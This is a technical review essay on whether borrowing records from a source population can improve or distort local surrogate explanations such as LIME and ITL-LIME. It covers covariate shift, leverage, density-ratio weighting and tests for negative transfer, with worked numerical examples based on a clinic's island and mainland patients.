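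On the iris flower dataset, the coefficients of neighbouring flowers differed by 0.044 with LINEX, compared with 0.319 with LIME, and LINEX's error was slightly lower. But on fashion images with realistic neighbours, LINEX's error was 0.100, compared with 0.001 for MeLIME, an existing method that uses the same kind of neighbours. A clinic could treat island and mainland patients as the two environments, though Dhurandhar and colleagues don't test this application. The mainland data could then shrink or remove a coefficient that was right for the island patients.

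Some widening is still useful. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) shows that surrogates fitted in very narrow neighbourhoods can generalise poorly because they have few points to learn from, while wide neighbourhoods are harder to fit. With only a few hundred patients, the clinic risks having too few points in a narrow neighbourhood.

The right inputs depend on what the explanation is for. The doctor needs fidelity on plausible patients nearby, while the engineer checking which columns the network uses also needs it on impossible ones. An auditor deciding whether another hospital can use the network needs fidelity on that hospital's patients. Test scores can't show which goal is right, because they also depend on which inputs are chosen. For example, when Han and colleagues compared seven methods, LIME and four others did best when the test replaced features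 with zeros, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients, which use the model's slope near the input, did best when the test added random noise.

### Choosing shifts from source data

Lakkaraju and colleagues use a general set of shifts because people often don't know in advance which ones will matter. Source data could narrow the set. For example, ROPE may change a patient's weight while leaving height and BMI the same, which is impossible. Mainland records would show that weight and BMI change together.

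ROPE already allows this, because $\Delta$ can be any convex polytope. The clinic could calculate how its average patient differs from the average in each of several mainland counties, and let $\Delta$ contain those differences and every mixture of them. It would need only the counties' averages, which an agency may be able to release when it can't release records. This use is untested, and averages wouldn't reveal changes in correlation.

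Evidence from language models suggests that knowing the actual shift can help a great deal. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features. They adapted these tools to new kinds of text using about 2,000 unlabelled samples of that activity, and measured how much the model's prediction weakened when they removed the 32 most important features.

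For one such tool on financial filings, adaptation raised this score from 1.03 to 1.62 in GPT-2 and from 0.83 to 1.65 in Pythia-1.4B. A method that prepares for unusual inputs by giving them extra weight in training reached only 1.00 and 0.98.

Lim and colleagues took their samples from the text on which they would use the tools. The clinic's equivalent is data from wherever it will use the network. Mainland records qualify only if the clinic plans to use the network on mainlanders or expects its own patients to become more like them.

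## Whether a borrowed instance can mislead when the target model labels it

The clinic's own network labels every borrowed record, so every label is correct for the purpose of explaining that network, and concept shift can't distort the fit. Only covariate shift remains. Most transfer methods have to assume this, but here the labeling guarantees it. Covariate shift could still produce a wrong explanation, even though the labels are correct.

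Borrowed instances can mislead even when the target model labels them, because the surrogate is simple. A straight line can't follow a curved model, and the best-fitting line depends on which part of the curve the points cover. Knab and colleagues list an overly simple surrogate and poor sampling among the causes of poor fidelity. Borrowing can combine the two by spreading the points over a wider part of the curve than one line can describe.

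### Straight models and curved ones

Suppose first that the network is linear across the neighbourhood, with $f(x)=\alpha+\beta^{\top}x$ for every record in it. A surrogate with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ then has no error. If the records vary enough to determine every coefficient, least squares will find this surrogate wherever the records lie and whatever positive weights they carry, so using ten mainlanders quite unlike the patient would do no harm.

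Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, give the general result for ordinary regression. If several populations have the same average response to any given input, the slopes of the best-fitting line depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that response is nonlinear. They write about real, noisy outcomes and don't discuss surrogates. But a surrogate is a regression on the network's outputs, so the result applies with the network in place of the average response.

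*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose one curve relates education to income for both men and women, but the two groups differ in how much education they have. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find two different slopes, and may wrongly conclude that education and income are related differently for men and women. In the clinic's case, linear surrogates for mainlanders and islanders could likewise have different coefficients although both describe the same nonlinear network, and an analyst could mistake this covariate shift for concept shift.

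Shimodaira (2000) showed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that, in large samples, equal weights are best if the fitted form is correct, even under covariate shift, while the density ratio is the best weight if the form is wrong. With moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two. A linear surrogate has the wrong form whenever the network is nonlinear within the neighbourhood, and most networks always are to some degree.

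Borrowed instances may mislead even when the network is exactly linear, if the surrogate can use only a few features. Suppose the output is $a-2b$ and the surrogate can use only $a$. If $b$ rises one for one with $a$ among islanders but is unrelated to it among mainlanders, the best coefficient for $a$ is $-1$ for islanders and $+1$ for mainlanders. Pooling equal numbers from each group, with similar spread in $a$, gives a coefficient of about zero, which describes neither group. Berk and colleagues make the same point about regressions that leave out a variable, where a coefficient can even change sign.

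By default, LIME replaces each value in a table with a one or a zero according to its range. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows that, for a linear model, LIME's average coefficients are then proportional to the model's true slopes. But the constants of proportionality depend on the kernel width and the boundaries of the ranges, so the size of a coefficient can change with the supplied data even when the model is linear. A surrogate fitted to the raw values avoids this.

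Switching to another kind of surrogate wouldn't remove the problem. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument to other types of regression. Any regression model that can't match the response exactly needs different parameters depending on where the inputs fall. The problem is smaller over a narrow range of inputs, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. The risk from a borrowed record therefore grows with its distance from the patient.

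### Three borrowed points that double a slope

A one-feature model, $f(x)=x^2$, is enough to show the harm. The explained instance is at $x=1$, where the true slope is 2. Three target points at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 have outputs 0.64, 1.00 and 1.44, and the least-squares line through them has a slope of exactly 2.

We then add three source points at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, which the target model correctly labels 7.84, 9.00 and 10.24. The line fitted to all six points has a slope of 4, so the doctor would think the feature matters twice as much as it does for this patient.

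Checking the surrogate at the explained instance wouldn't reveal the error. The two lines are

$$g_T(x)=1.03+2(x-1),\qquad g_{S+T}(x)=1.03+4(x-1),$$

and both predict 1.03 at $x=1$, where the model's output is 1. An AUC computed on the three target points would also miss it, because both lines rise with $x$ and so rank the points in the same order. The mean squared error over those points does reveal it. It is 0.0004 for the first line and 0.107 for the second, about 300 times as large. The adapted negative transfer gap is therefore positive, provided that the test set includes points on either side of the patient.

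Each line is the best summary of its own points. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct without stating the assumptions behind each, including which neighbourhood counts as local. In this example, the doctor made that choice by asking about the patient at $x=1$, so a line for everyone between 0.8 and 3.2 answers a different question.

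Kernel weights ought to help, since the source points are about ten times as far from the patient as the outer target points. The table uses ITL-LIME's kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, at three widths. (The original LIME formula has no factor of 2, so a width of 1 there corresponds to 0.71 here.)

| Neighbourhood | Source points' share of the weight | Share of the spread due to the gap between groups | Slope |
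|---|---|---|---|
| Target points only | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| All six, equal weights | 50% | 97% | 4.00 |
| All six, width 1 | 12% | 94% | 3.86 |
| All six, width 0.71 | 2% | 75% | 3.44 |
| All six, width 0.5 | 0.07% | 8% | 2.15 |

At width 1, the source points have only an eighth of the total weight, yet the slope barely falls. The formula for a weighted slope shows why:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\,f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

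where $w_i$ is the kernel weight of point $i$ and $\bar x$ is the weighted average of the inputs. The denominator is the weighted spread of the points, and it multiplies each weight by a squared distance. A distant point can therefore have a small weight and still dominate the fit. This pull is its leverage. Here almost all the spread comes from the gap between the two groups, so the fitted slope stays close to that of a line joining one group to the other.

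For a quadratic model, the slope of the joining line differs from the true slope at the patient by half the model's second derivative times the gap. With a second derivative of 2 and a gap of 2, the error is 2. The number of borrowed points hardly matters, since even a single source point at 3.0, with the same weight as each target point, would give a slope of 3.94.

A width of 0.5 nearly solves the problem, but at that width the source points have less than a thousandth of the weight, so the clinic has in effect stopped borrowing. It would have done slightly better with the target points alone.

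The kernel may protect the explanation less than this in ITL-LIME, because Raza and colleagues compute their weights from distances between encodings, while a record's leverage depends on the feature values that enter the linear fit. If the encoder placed the three source points right beside the patient, they would keep their full weight and the slope would be 4 at any kernel width.

### One borrowed point that separates two features

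Leverage can also improve an explanation. Suppose the model is $f=3a-b$ and the target points $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ have outputs of 0, 2 and 4. The two features rise together, as BMI and waist circumference did in an earlier example, so any two coefficients that add to 2 fit these points perfectly.

Ordinary least squares has no unique solution here. LIME's default software uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg report that the default penalty is so light that the results normally match ordinary least squares. But when many solutions fit equally well, even a very light penalty determines the result, which here is the solution with the smallest coefficients, $(1,1)$. The doctor would conclude that $b$ raises the output, when it lowers it.

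Now the clinic borrows one source point at $(1,0)$, which the target model labels 3. Only the coefficients $(3,-1)$ fit all four points, so a lightly penalised surrogate recovers the model almost exactly. The borrowed point needs very little weight to do this, because it only has to outweigh the penalty. Even a weight twice the penalty would move the coefficients about halfway, to $(2,0)$.

Measuring fidelity on the target points wouldn't show the improvement. Both $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ match the model perfectly on all three, so the adapted gap is zero unless the test set includes someone whose $a$ and $b$ differ. If $a$ and $b$ are equal for every islander, both surrogates predict the network's output equally well for all of them. The choice of surrogate still matters to a doctor who wants to know what would happen if a treatment changed $a$ but not $b$.

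An artificial copy at $(1,0)$ would do the same, but without evidence that such a person exists.

The borrowed point is the only one that distinguishes $a$ from $b$, so any curvature that affects its label also changes the coefficients. Suppose the model is $3a-b+0.5(a-b)^2$. The target outputs stay the same, but the output at $(1,0)$ becomes 3.5 and the coefficients become $(3.5,-1.5)$. The true slopes at the point $(1,1)$ are still $(3,-1)$, so borrowing still gives a much better answer than the original coefficients $(1,1)$. However, the surrogate passes through all four points exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal the remaining error. If the coefficient on the squared term were 2, the fit would be $(5,-3)$, which is as far from the true slopes as the original coefficients were.

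### Patients unlike any in the training data

In both examples, the model follows the same formula at the borrowed points as it does near the patient. A trained network might not, because its training data may have included no one like the borrowed mainlander. Its output for that mainlander may therefore have little to do with how it makes predictions for islanders.

Take two models that both equal $x^2$ up to $x=1.5$, which covers all the target points. Beyond that, one continues as $x^2$ and the other stays flat at 2.25. Their predictions are identical for patients in the target range, and both have a slope of 2 at $x=1$. When the three source points are included at equal weight, the surrogate's slope is 4 for the first model and 0.62 for the second.

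Real models can differ in a similar way. Raza and colleagues explained a deep neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The support vector machine's score is a constant plus a sum of bumps centred on training records. Far from all of those records, the bumps are close to zero, so every input gets roughly the same score. In a neural network built from ReLU units, the most common kind, the score eventually changes linearly as the input moves in any direction, so the predicted probability often heads towards 0 or 1. The two models could therefore agree on every islander but disagree completely about an unusual mainlander.

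The target model's output on an unfamiliar borrowed instance is still part of how the model behaves. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject the common complaint that unfamiliar inputs leave it unclear why a prediction changed. They argue that for a single trained model the cause is clear, because somebody changed the input and this changed the output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. An auditor considering whether to use the network on the mainland would need these outputs.

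Hase and colleagues still think building explanations on unfamiliar inputs is a mistake. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but where the model had no data, its output depends heavily on its random starting weights and the designer's settings. The paper's example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A common way to explain its predictions is to replace the word with a mask symbol and measure how the output changes. That symbol never appeared in the sentiment training data, so every explanation relies on an output that the data did little to determine.

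*LIME-LLM* (2026) describes predictions on broken sentences, such as those LIME produces by deleting words, as unreliable and a source of noise in the surrogate. "Noise" is slightly misleading, because the model always gives the same output for the same input, and drawing more altered copies of the same kind won't average the problem away. The variation would appear only if the clinic retrained the network from different starting weights. Doing this a few times would be a reasonable check on borrowed records. If the retrained networks agree about the islanders but disagree widely about a mainlander, the original network's output for that mainlander is probably an accident of training.

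The second argument seems stronger for a doctor with an island patient, because an arbitrary output for someone very different can only distort the explanation.

This doesn't count against mainlanders whose records closely resemble those of several islanders, because the network was trained on similar patients. But a record can be real and still be unlike any in the island's training data. With only a few hundred training records, this may be true even of fairly ordinary mainlanders.

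Hase and colleagues propose training the model on the kind of altered inputs that the explanations will use. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. But as with DRE, the clinic would then be explaining a new network instead of its existing one.

### What takes the place of label noise

People usually pool data to reduce variance, accepting some bias in return. *When to Transfer* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin, 2025) describes this tradeoff for linear regression. Source records add bias if their true coefficients differ from the target's, but they average out the noise in the labels. Pooling reduces the total error when target labels are few and the coefficients are similar.

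A deterministic target model has no label noise, so borrowing loses that benefit. If the model were also exactly linear, the source and target coefficients would be identical, and an unpenalised fit to the target points alone would be perfect. Borrowing could then help only by filling a gap in the target data, as the point $(1,0)$ did.

For a curved model, the fit still varies from sample to sample. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of five points from the same noiseless curve. The points lie in different places, so the two fitted lines differ. If the curve is replaced with a straight line, the two fits coincide. For one feature and a large sample, the variance of the slope is approximately

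$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)\approx\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x-\mu)^2\,\bigl(\eta(x)^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2\bigr)\bigr]}{N s^4},$$

where $N$ is the number of points, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the inputs, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the label noise. The term $\eta(x)$ is the vertical distance between the curve and the best line. For a surrogate, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is zero but $\eta$ is not, so curvature takes the place of noise. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derive the same two-part variance for fits that use density-ratio weights.

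For $f(x)=x^2$, with $N$ inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred on the patient with standard deviation $s$, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{10/N}$. With forty inputs and $s=0.2$, the typical error is about 0.1 around the true slope of 2, even though every label is exact.

This changes how wide the neighbourhood should be. With ordinary label noise, the slope's standard deviation is $\sigma_\varepsilon/(s\sqrt N)$, which grows as the neighbourhood narrows because noisy points that lie close together give a poor estimate of the slope. With noiseless labels, the standard deviation shrinks as the neighbourhood narrows, and so does the error from distant points. A narrow neighbourhood is therefore better for the same number of points, and the usual reason for tolerating distant records no longer applies.

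A clinic that uses only real records can't add points to a narrow neighbourhood whenever it needs them, as it could with artificial points. If its records were spread evenly over ten columns, halving the width of the neighbourhood in every column would leave about one record in a thousand. By the formula's scaling, the variance would rise roughly 250-fold. Mainland records are most useful here, if some of them are close to the patient, because they add nearby points without widening the neighbourhood.

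Borrowed instances can also help when the target data barely separate two features. Suppose the middle target point of the earlier example is moved to $(1,1.1)$ and the model is given a slight bend, becoming $3a-b+0.1a^2$. The true slopes at the middle point are $(3.2,-1)$, but the linear surrogate fitted to the three target points has coefficients $(4.2,-2)$. The bend shifts the middle output by only 0.1 relative to a straight line, but $a$ and $b$ also differ by only 0.1 at that point and are equal at the other two, so the shift causes an error of 1 in each coefficient. Label noise would be amplified in the same way. Borrowing the point $(1,0)$ brings the coefficients to $(3.14,-0.94)$.

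The clinic can estimate this variation by resampling its records, together with the network's outputs, and refitting the surrogate each time. This is a form of the bootstrap, and Buja and colleagues show that it remains valid in large samples even when the labels contain no noise. The textbook formula for standard errors is not valid in this case because it treats curvature as random noise of equal size everywhere. In their regression on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, the bootstrap standard error for the share of vacant property was 1.39, compared with 0.90 from the textbook formula. For median income it was 0.11, compared with 0.19.

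Resampling shows how much the coefficients vary, but not whether they are centred on the right value. If the clinic resampled the six points from the $x^2$ example, most of the fitted slopes would be close to 4, even though the slope at the patient is 2.

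## Whether weighting and selection can prevent negative transfer

In the $x^2$ example, three distant mainlanders doubled the slope even though the target model had labelled them correctly. The clinic could give such records less weight or leave them out. Methods for doing this differ mainly in the information they use. A kernel, with or without an encoder, uses the distance between a borrowed record and the patient. A density ratio compares how common such records are on the island and on the mainland. An acceptance test compares the surrogate's errors on island patients with and without the borrowed records. Only the acceptance test measures negative transfer itself, and it requires data from island patients.

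### Correcting the mix of patients

The density ratio is the standard correction for covariate shift, but the clinic would have to estimate it. One way is to train a classifier to tell island records from mainland ones. The formula in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, is then

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\cdot\frac{n_S}{n_T},$$

where $p(x)$ is the classifier's probability that record $x$ comes from the target, and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target records. With 30,000 mainlanders and 300 islanders, a record with a probability of 2% gets a weight of about 2. At 1% the weight would be about 1, and at 3% about 3. An error of one percentage point in the classifier therefore changes the weight by half, and the classifier has only 300 islanders to learn from.

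Even accurate ratios cause trouble when some of them are large. Suppose people over 70 make up 30% of the island's patients but only 1% of the mainland's. In a sample of 1,000 mainlanders, the ten people over 70 each get a weight of 30, and everyone else gets about 0.71. If those ten happen to be unusual, they can distort the whole fit. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

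The effective sample size equals the number of records when all the weights are the same. Here it is about 105, so the clinic has the equivalent of 105 mainlanders instead of 1,000. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) links the effective sample size to the average squared ratio, which also controls the variance of the weighted loss.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe two milder versions. The flattened weight raises the ratio $w$ to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The relative weight divides the target density by a mixture of the two densities, which gives

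$$r(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{(1-\lambda)P_S(x)+\lambda P_T(x)}=\frac{w(x)}{(1-\lambda)+\lambda w(x)}$$

and can never exceed $1/\lambda$. Both versions reduce variance, but they no longer reproduce the island's mix of patients, as the same 1,000 mainlanders show:

| Weighting | Weight of each person over 70 | Weight of everyone else | Over-70s' share of the weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
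| None | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Full density ratio | 30 | 0.71 | 30% | 105 |
| Flattened, $\lambda=0.5$ | 5.5 | 0.84 | 6% | 787 |
| Relative, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.9 | 0.83 | 2% | 983 |

There is no agreed way to choose $\lambda$. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses a flattening power of about 0.36 to keep the effective sample size at 30% of the test set. This limits the variance but does not account for the remaining bias.

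Some ratios have no upper limit. If the source and target follow bell curves of the same width centred on 0 and 1, the ratio is $e^{x-1/2}$, which grows indefinitely. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), a popular way of estimating the ratio by least squares then gives very different answers from one sample to the next. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, therefore estimate the relative ratio first, cap it, and convert it back with

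$$w=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,r}{1-\lambda r}.$$

The cap matters because converting a relative ratio to an ordinary one magnifies errors. With $\lambda=0.5$, a relative ratio of 1.94 corresponds to an ordinary ratio of 32, and one of 1.98 to 99. Liu and colleagues prove that regression with these weights learns at a nearly optimal rate given enough unlabelled records from both domains. The clinic has plenty from the mainland but only a few hundred from the island, so it can't rely much on this result.

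In their 2026 paper on model averaging, Zhang and colleagues fit a linear regression at each of several powers of the density ratio, from 0 to 1, rather than choosing one power. They then average the fits in proportions that minimise an estimate of the target error. In one test, they predicted US birth weights in 2024 from records of births in 2016. With 50 records from 2016, the averaged model's error exceeded that of the best method in each run by 0.0103 squared kilograms, compared with 0.0112 for no weighting and 0.0142 for the full density ratio. The full ratio came last at all four sample sizes, up to 200 records, and capping the largest tenth of the ratios barely helped.

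In their simulations, stronger weighting became more useful as label noise fell. A surrogate's labels contain no noise, so weighting by the full ratio might work better for the clinic than it did for birth weights. This is only an extrapolation, because curvature still makes the fit vary from sample to sample, and large ratios amplify that variation too.

### Why a density ratio does not make a neighbourhood local

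Suppose the clinic knows the density ratio exactly, the target model is $x^2$, and islanders are spread evenly from 0 to 4. Correctly weighted mainlanders then have the same spread, and the best line through them has a slope of 4. The clinic would get this slope for every patient, because the weights don't depend on the patient, but the true slope is 2 at $x=1$ and 6 at $x=3$.

The clinic could multiply the density ratio by a kernel weight, which ITL-LIME does not do. How much the ratio helps would depend on the kernel's width. Suppose islanders are spread evenly around $x=1$, and mainlanders become about 2.7 times as common with each unit increase in $x$. Without the ratio, a large sample of mainlanders gives a slope of 2.08 with a kernel of width 0.2 and a slope of 4 with a kernel of width 1. Including the ratio brings both slopes to 2, although for the wide kernel this exact result depends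 on the curve being a parabola.

In a narrow neighbourhood, the density ratio is nearly the same for every record, and multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change a least-squares fit. Weighting by the density ratio therefore matters most when the neighbourhood is too wide for the explanation to be local.

### What the encoder's weights can control

Raza and colleagues present their encoder as a way to control the influence of borrowed records and reduce the risk of negative transfer. They train it without labels and use the target model's outputs only in the final fit. They also don't use the records' origins in training, so the weights don't correct the mix of island and mainland inputs.

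The encoder may therefore place two records close together even if the target model gives them very different outputs. If the model's output jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 at a certain glucose level, two people just above and below that level could have almost the same encoding and weight.

LIME's kernel has the same limit, since it too depends only on inputs. Two similar records with different outputs can still be useful to the linear fit, which uses each record's feature values as well as its output. If the output rises steadily with glucose, for example, the two records help to estimate the slope. They harm the fit when the output changes too abruptly for one line to follow, and neither LIME's kernel nor the encoder can detect that.

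This is a good reply to the complaint about outputs, but ITL-LIME still has less protection than LIME against high-leverage points. This is because LIME measures distance with the same features that enter its linear fit, while ITL-LIME measures it in the encoder's representation.

Weights that depend on the target model's outputs can distort the surrogate's coefficients. Suppose the target model is $a+b$ and the surrogate can use only $a$. If the clinic keeps only records with the same output as the patient, $b$ falls whenever $a$ rises, so the surrogate's coefficient for $a$ is zero. Yoon and colleagues' selector uses the target model's outputs, and its training objective would allow a flat surrogate like this one, although the selector recovered true coefficients well in their synthetic tests.

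### The discriminator gate

Wang and colleagues, who defined the negative transfer gap, also proposed a method to prevent it. They began with domain-adversarial networks, which learn features that look alike in the source and target. Wang and colleagues objected that such networks treat every source example as useful, when some have labels that would mislead on the target. Their method, the discriminator gate, uses a second network to estimate the probability $q$ that an input and its label come from the target. Each source example then gets the weight

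$$\omega=\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which estimates the density of that input and label together in the target, divided by their density in the source. A picture of a mug labelled "bicycle" should get little weight, because such pairs are rare in the target.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each source image a 70% chance of being corrupted and, separately, a 70% chance of getting a random label. The target had at most three labelled images per class. They compared six methods on eight tasks, with and without the gate. Negative transfer occurred in 35 of the 48 method-task combinations without the gate and in four with it, each time by less than one percentage point. The average gain in accuracy ranged from 4.8 to 14.0 points, depending on the method.

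The full method also uses target labels to align the features of the two domains, so the weights alone don't account for this success. When Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task, average accuracy across four settings was 65.2% with target data alone, 66.0% with the gate alone and 71.2% with the full method. In the two settings with 30% of the target images labelled, the gate alone did worse than target data alone.

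The gate would also lose its main advantage if the clinic used it for explanations. When the target model $f$ labels every record, the label adds no information to the input, so

$$\frac{P_T\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)}{P_S\bigl(x,f(x)\bigr)}=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

It follows from the formula that the gate's weight is then the ordinary density ratio, though Wang and colleagues don't discuss surrogates. The gate is designed to filter out records with misleading labels, and there are none here.

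### Narrowing the neighbourhood

A simpler remedy in the $x^2$ example is a kernel that falls to zero beyond a distance of 0.5. This excludes the mainlanders near $x=3$, and the slope returns to 2. ITL-LIME's kernel gets close to zero but never reaches it, so distant records can still affect the fit.

In *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) analyse a method with such a cut-off. They fit a polynomial to all the source and target records near one point, using the same neighbourhood width for both, so they don't need a density ratio or to know which domain each record came from.

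Their theory assumes that the source fills all $D$ dimensions of the input space while the target lies near a surface with only $d$ dimensions. When the target is close enough to that surface, the best width is

$$h=C\left(n_S^{\frac{2\beta+d}{2\beta+D}}+n_T\right)^{-\frac{1}{2\beta+d}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how smooth the function is. With $D=10$, $d=3$ and $\beta=2$, the power on $n_S$ is one half, so 30,000 mainlanders count as only about 173 extra islanders. Added to 300 islanders, they would narrow the neighbourhood by about 6%. They count for so little because most of them lie too far from the surface to fall inside a small neighbourhood. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for the clinic, because the same biological relations restrict mainlanders' measurements too.

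By this formula, the clinic should use a narrower neighbourhood when it has more source data. Borrowing a whole cluster of mainlanders, as ITL-LIME appears to do, can widen the neighbourhood instead.

In simulations with five features, adding source data greatly reduced the error at a point that both domains covered, especially when there were few target records. At a point that only the target covered, the result was the same as with target data alone, so borrowing did no harm. (The coordinates given for that point lie inside the stated source range and outside the target one, so the paper has probably swapped the two ranges.)

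This protection has two limits when the goal is an explanation. The theory concerns the predicted value at one point, but the doctor reads the slopes. In the $x^2$ example, the good and bad lines predicted the same value for the patient and differed only in slope. The formula also balances curvature against label noise. Since the target model's labels have no noise, the clinic could use a narrower neighbourhood than the formula recommends, as long as it keeps enough records to fit the line.

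When the smoothness is unknown, Wang, Deb and Mukherjee compare estimates from several widths and keep roughly the widest width whose estimate still agrees with those from narrower widths. The clinic could do the same with the surrogate's coefficients and stop widening the neighbourhood once the coefficients begin to change.

### Estimating the gain before borrowing

In their survey of negative transfer, Zhang and colleagues found only a few methods designed to do at least as well with source data as without it, which they call "secure transfer" methods. A more recent one, by Cherkaoui and colleagues, estimates how much each batch of source records would reduce the target error and uses the batch only if the estimate is favourable.

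They assume that each domain follows its own linear relation plus noise, with coefficients $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$. For ridge regression, the transfer gain from $n$ source records is

$$\Delta(n)=\xi_T-\xi(n),$$

where $\xi_T$ and $\xi(n)$ are the expected squared errors on a set of target validation inputs, without and with the source records:

$$\xi_T=\lambda_T^2\lVert U\theta_T\rVert^2+\sigma_T^2\operatorname{tr}\bigl(UG_TU^{\top}\bigr),$$

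$$\xi(n)=\bigl\lVert V\bigl(G_S(\theta_S-\theta_T)-\lambda_c\theta_T\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(V(\sigma_T^2G_T+\sigma_S^2G_S)V^{\top}\bigr).$$

In each formula, the first term is bias and the second is variance caused by label noise. The noise variances are $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$, and the ridge penalties are $\lambda_T$ without the source data and $\lambda_c$ with it. The matrices $G_T=X_T^{\top}X_T$ and $G_S=X_S^{\top}X_S$ measure how widely the inputs vary in each domain. The matrix $X_v$ holds the validation inputs, $U=X_v(G_T+\lambda_TI)^{-1}$, and $V=X_v(G_T+G_S+\lambda_cI)^{-1}$.

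The formulas become much simpler with one feature, no intercept, no penalty and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in both domains. Borrowing then helps exactly when

$$(\theta_S-\theta_T)^2<\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{G_T}+\frac{1}{G_S}\right).$$

For example, with $G_T=10$, $G_S=40$ and $\sigma=1$, the two coefficients may differ by up to 0.35. Noisier labels allow a larger difference, because the extra records then average out more noise.

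The true coefficients are unknown, so Cherkaoui and colleagues replace them with estimates to get an estimated gain $\hat\Delta(n)$. Their formal test accepts a batch only if

$$\hat\Delta(n)-b(n)-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\hat\Delta(n)\bigr]\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}>0,$$

where $b(n)$ corrects for a bias that the ridge penalties introduce. The chance of accepting a batch that doesn't help is then at most $\delta$. With several sources, the algorithm can score a batch from each, add the best one to the target data, update the fit and repeat.

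This test can be too strict in practice, so they use a looser rule, which accepts a batch if

$$\hat\Delta(n)-\alpha\sqrt{\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}\bigl[\hat\Delta(n)\bigr]}>0,$$

with $\alpha=0.01$ in every experiment. By their own bound, limiting the error rate to 5% would take an $\alpha$ of about 4.4, while 0.01 corresponds to $\delta=0.9999$. The formal guarantee therefore says almost nothing about the rule they tested, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

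In simulations with linear data and 50 features, the rule used source records when the two sets of coefficients were close and stopped using them once the coefficients were about 0.5 apart. On average, it never did worse than using target data alone. On two real datasets, it improved little on using target data alone, though on one it avoided the harm from pooling all the source and target data. Cherkaoui and colleagues attribute the small gains to the data not being linear.

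### When the labels have no noise

The transfer-gain rule doesn't apply to a surrogate. Its formulas hold the inputs fixed and average over label noise, but the target model's labels have no noise.

If $\sigma^2=0$, the right-hand side of the simplified condition is zero, which implies that borrowing can never help, however close the coefficients are. This is correct for an exactly linear network, unless the borrowed records fill a gap in the target data.

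For a curved network, the clinic might estimate $\sigma^2$ from the surrogate's errors. But those errors come from curvature, and Cherkaoui and colleagues assume noise with zero mean and the same variance everywhere. Near the edge of a neighbourhood, a straight line may always predict too low a value, and more records from the same place won't remove this bias. The model-averaging method of Zhang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it also estimates a noise variance from the errors of a linear fit.

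The clinic can label all its island patients, so it can measure the surrogate's error with and without the mainland records and doesn't need these formulas.

### A check with and without the borrowed records

The following procedure is a proposal based on the adapted negative transfer gap, not a published method:

1. Set aside some of the island patients most similar to the explained instance, and label them with the target model.
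2. Fit one surrogate to the remaining island neighbours.
3. Fit another in the same way after adding the mainland records.
4. Compare their mean squared errors on the patients set aside, and keep the mainland records only if the error falls.

Testing on held-out target data requires no assumption about label noise or the shape of the target model. In the $x^2$ example, suppose the clinic sets aside two more islanders, at 0.9 and 1.1. The mean squared error on these two is 0.0003 without the mainlanders' data and 0.040 with it, so the clinic leaves the mainlanders out.

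But with few neighbours, the check can give the wrong answer. If the only patient set aside is at 0.99, the surrogate with a slope of 4 happens to predict that patient's output more accurately than the one with a slope of 2, so the clinic keeps the mainlanders. The two lines cross at $x=1$ and give almost the same prediction near that point, so a test patient there is little help in choosing between the slopes. The clinic needs test patients on both sides of the explained instance for every feature in the explanation, and it may not have them if there are ten features and only a few hundred records.

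The surrogate with mainland records could also do better by chance. If each surrogate were equally likely to be closer to the target model's output for any given patient, the one with mainland records would be closer for all four test patients one time in 16. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a unanimous result would need at least five patients to meet the standard. The risk of a chance result grows if the clinic tries several kernel widths or mainland counties and keeps whichever does best on the same patients.

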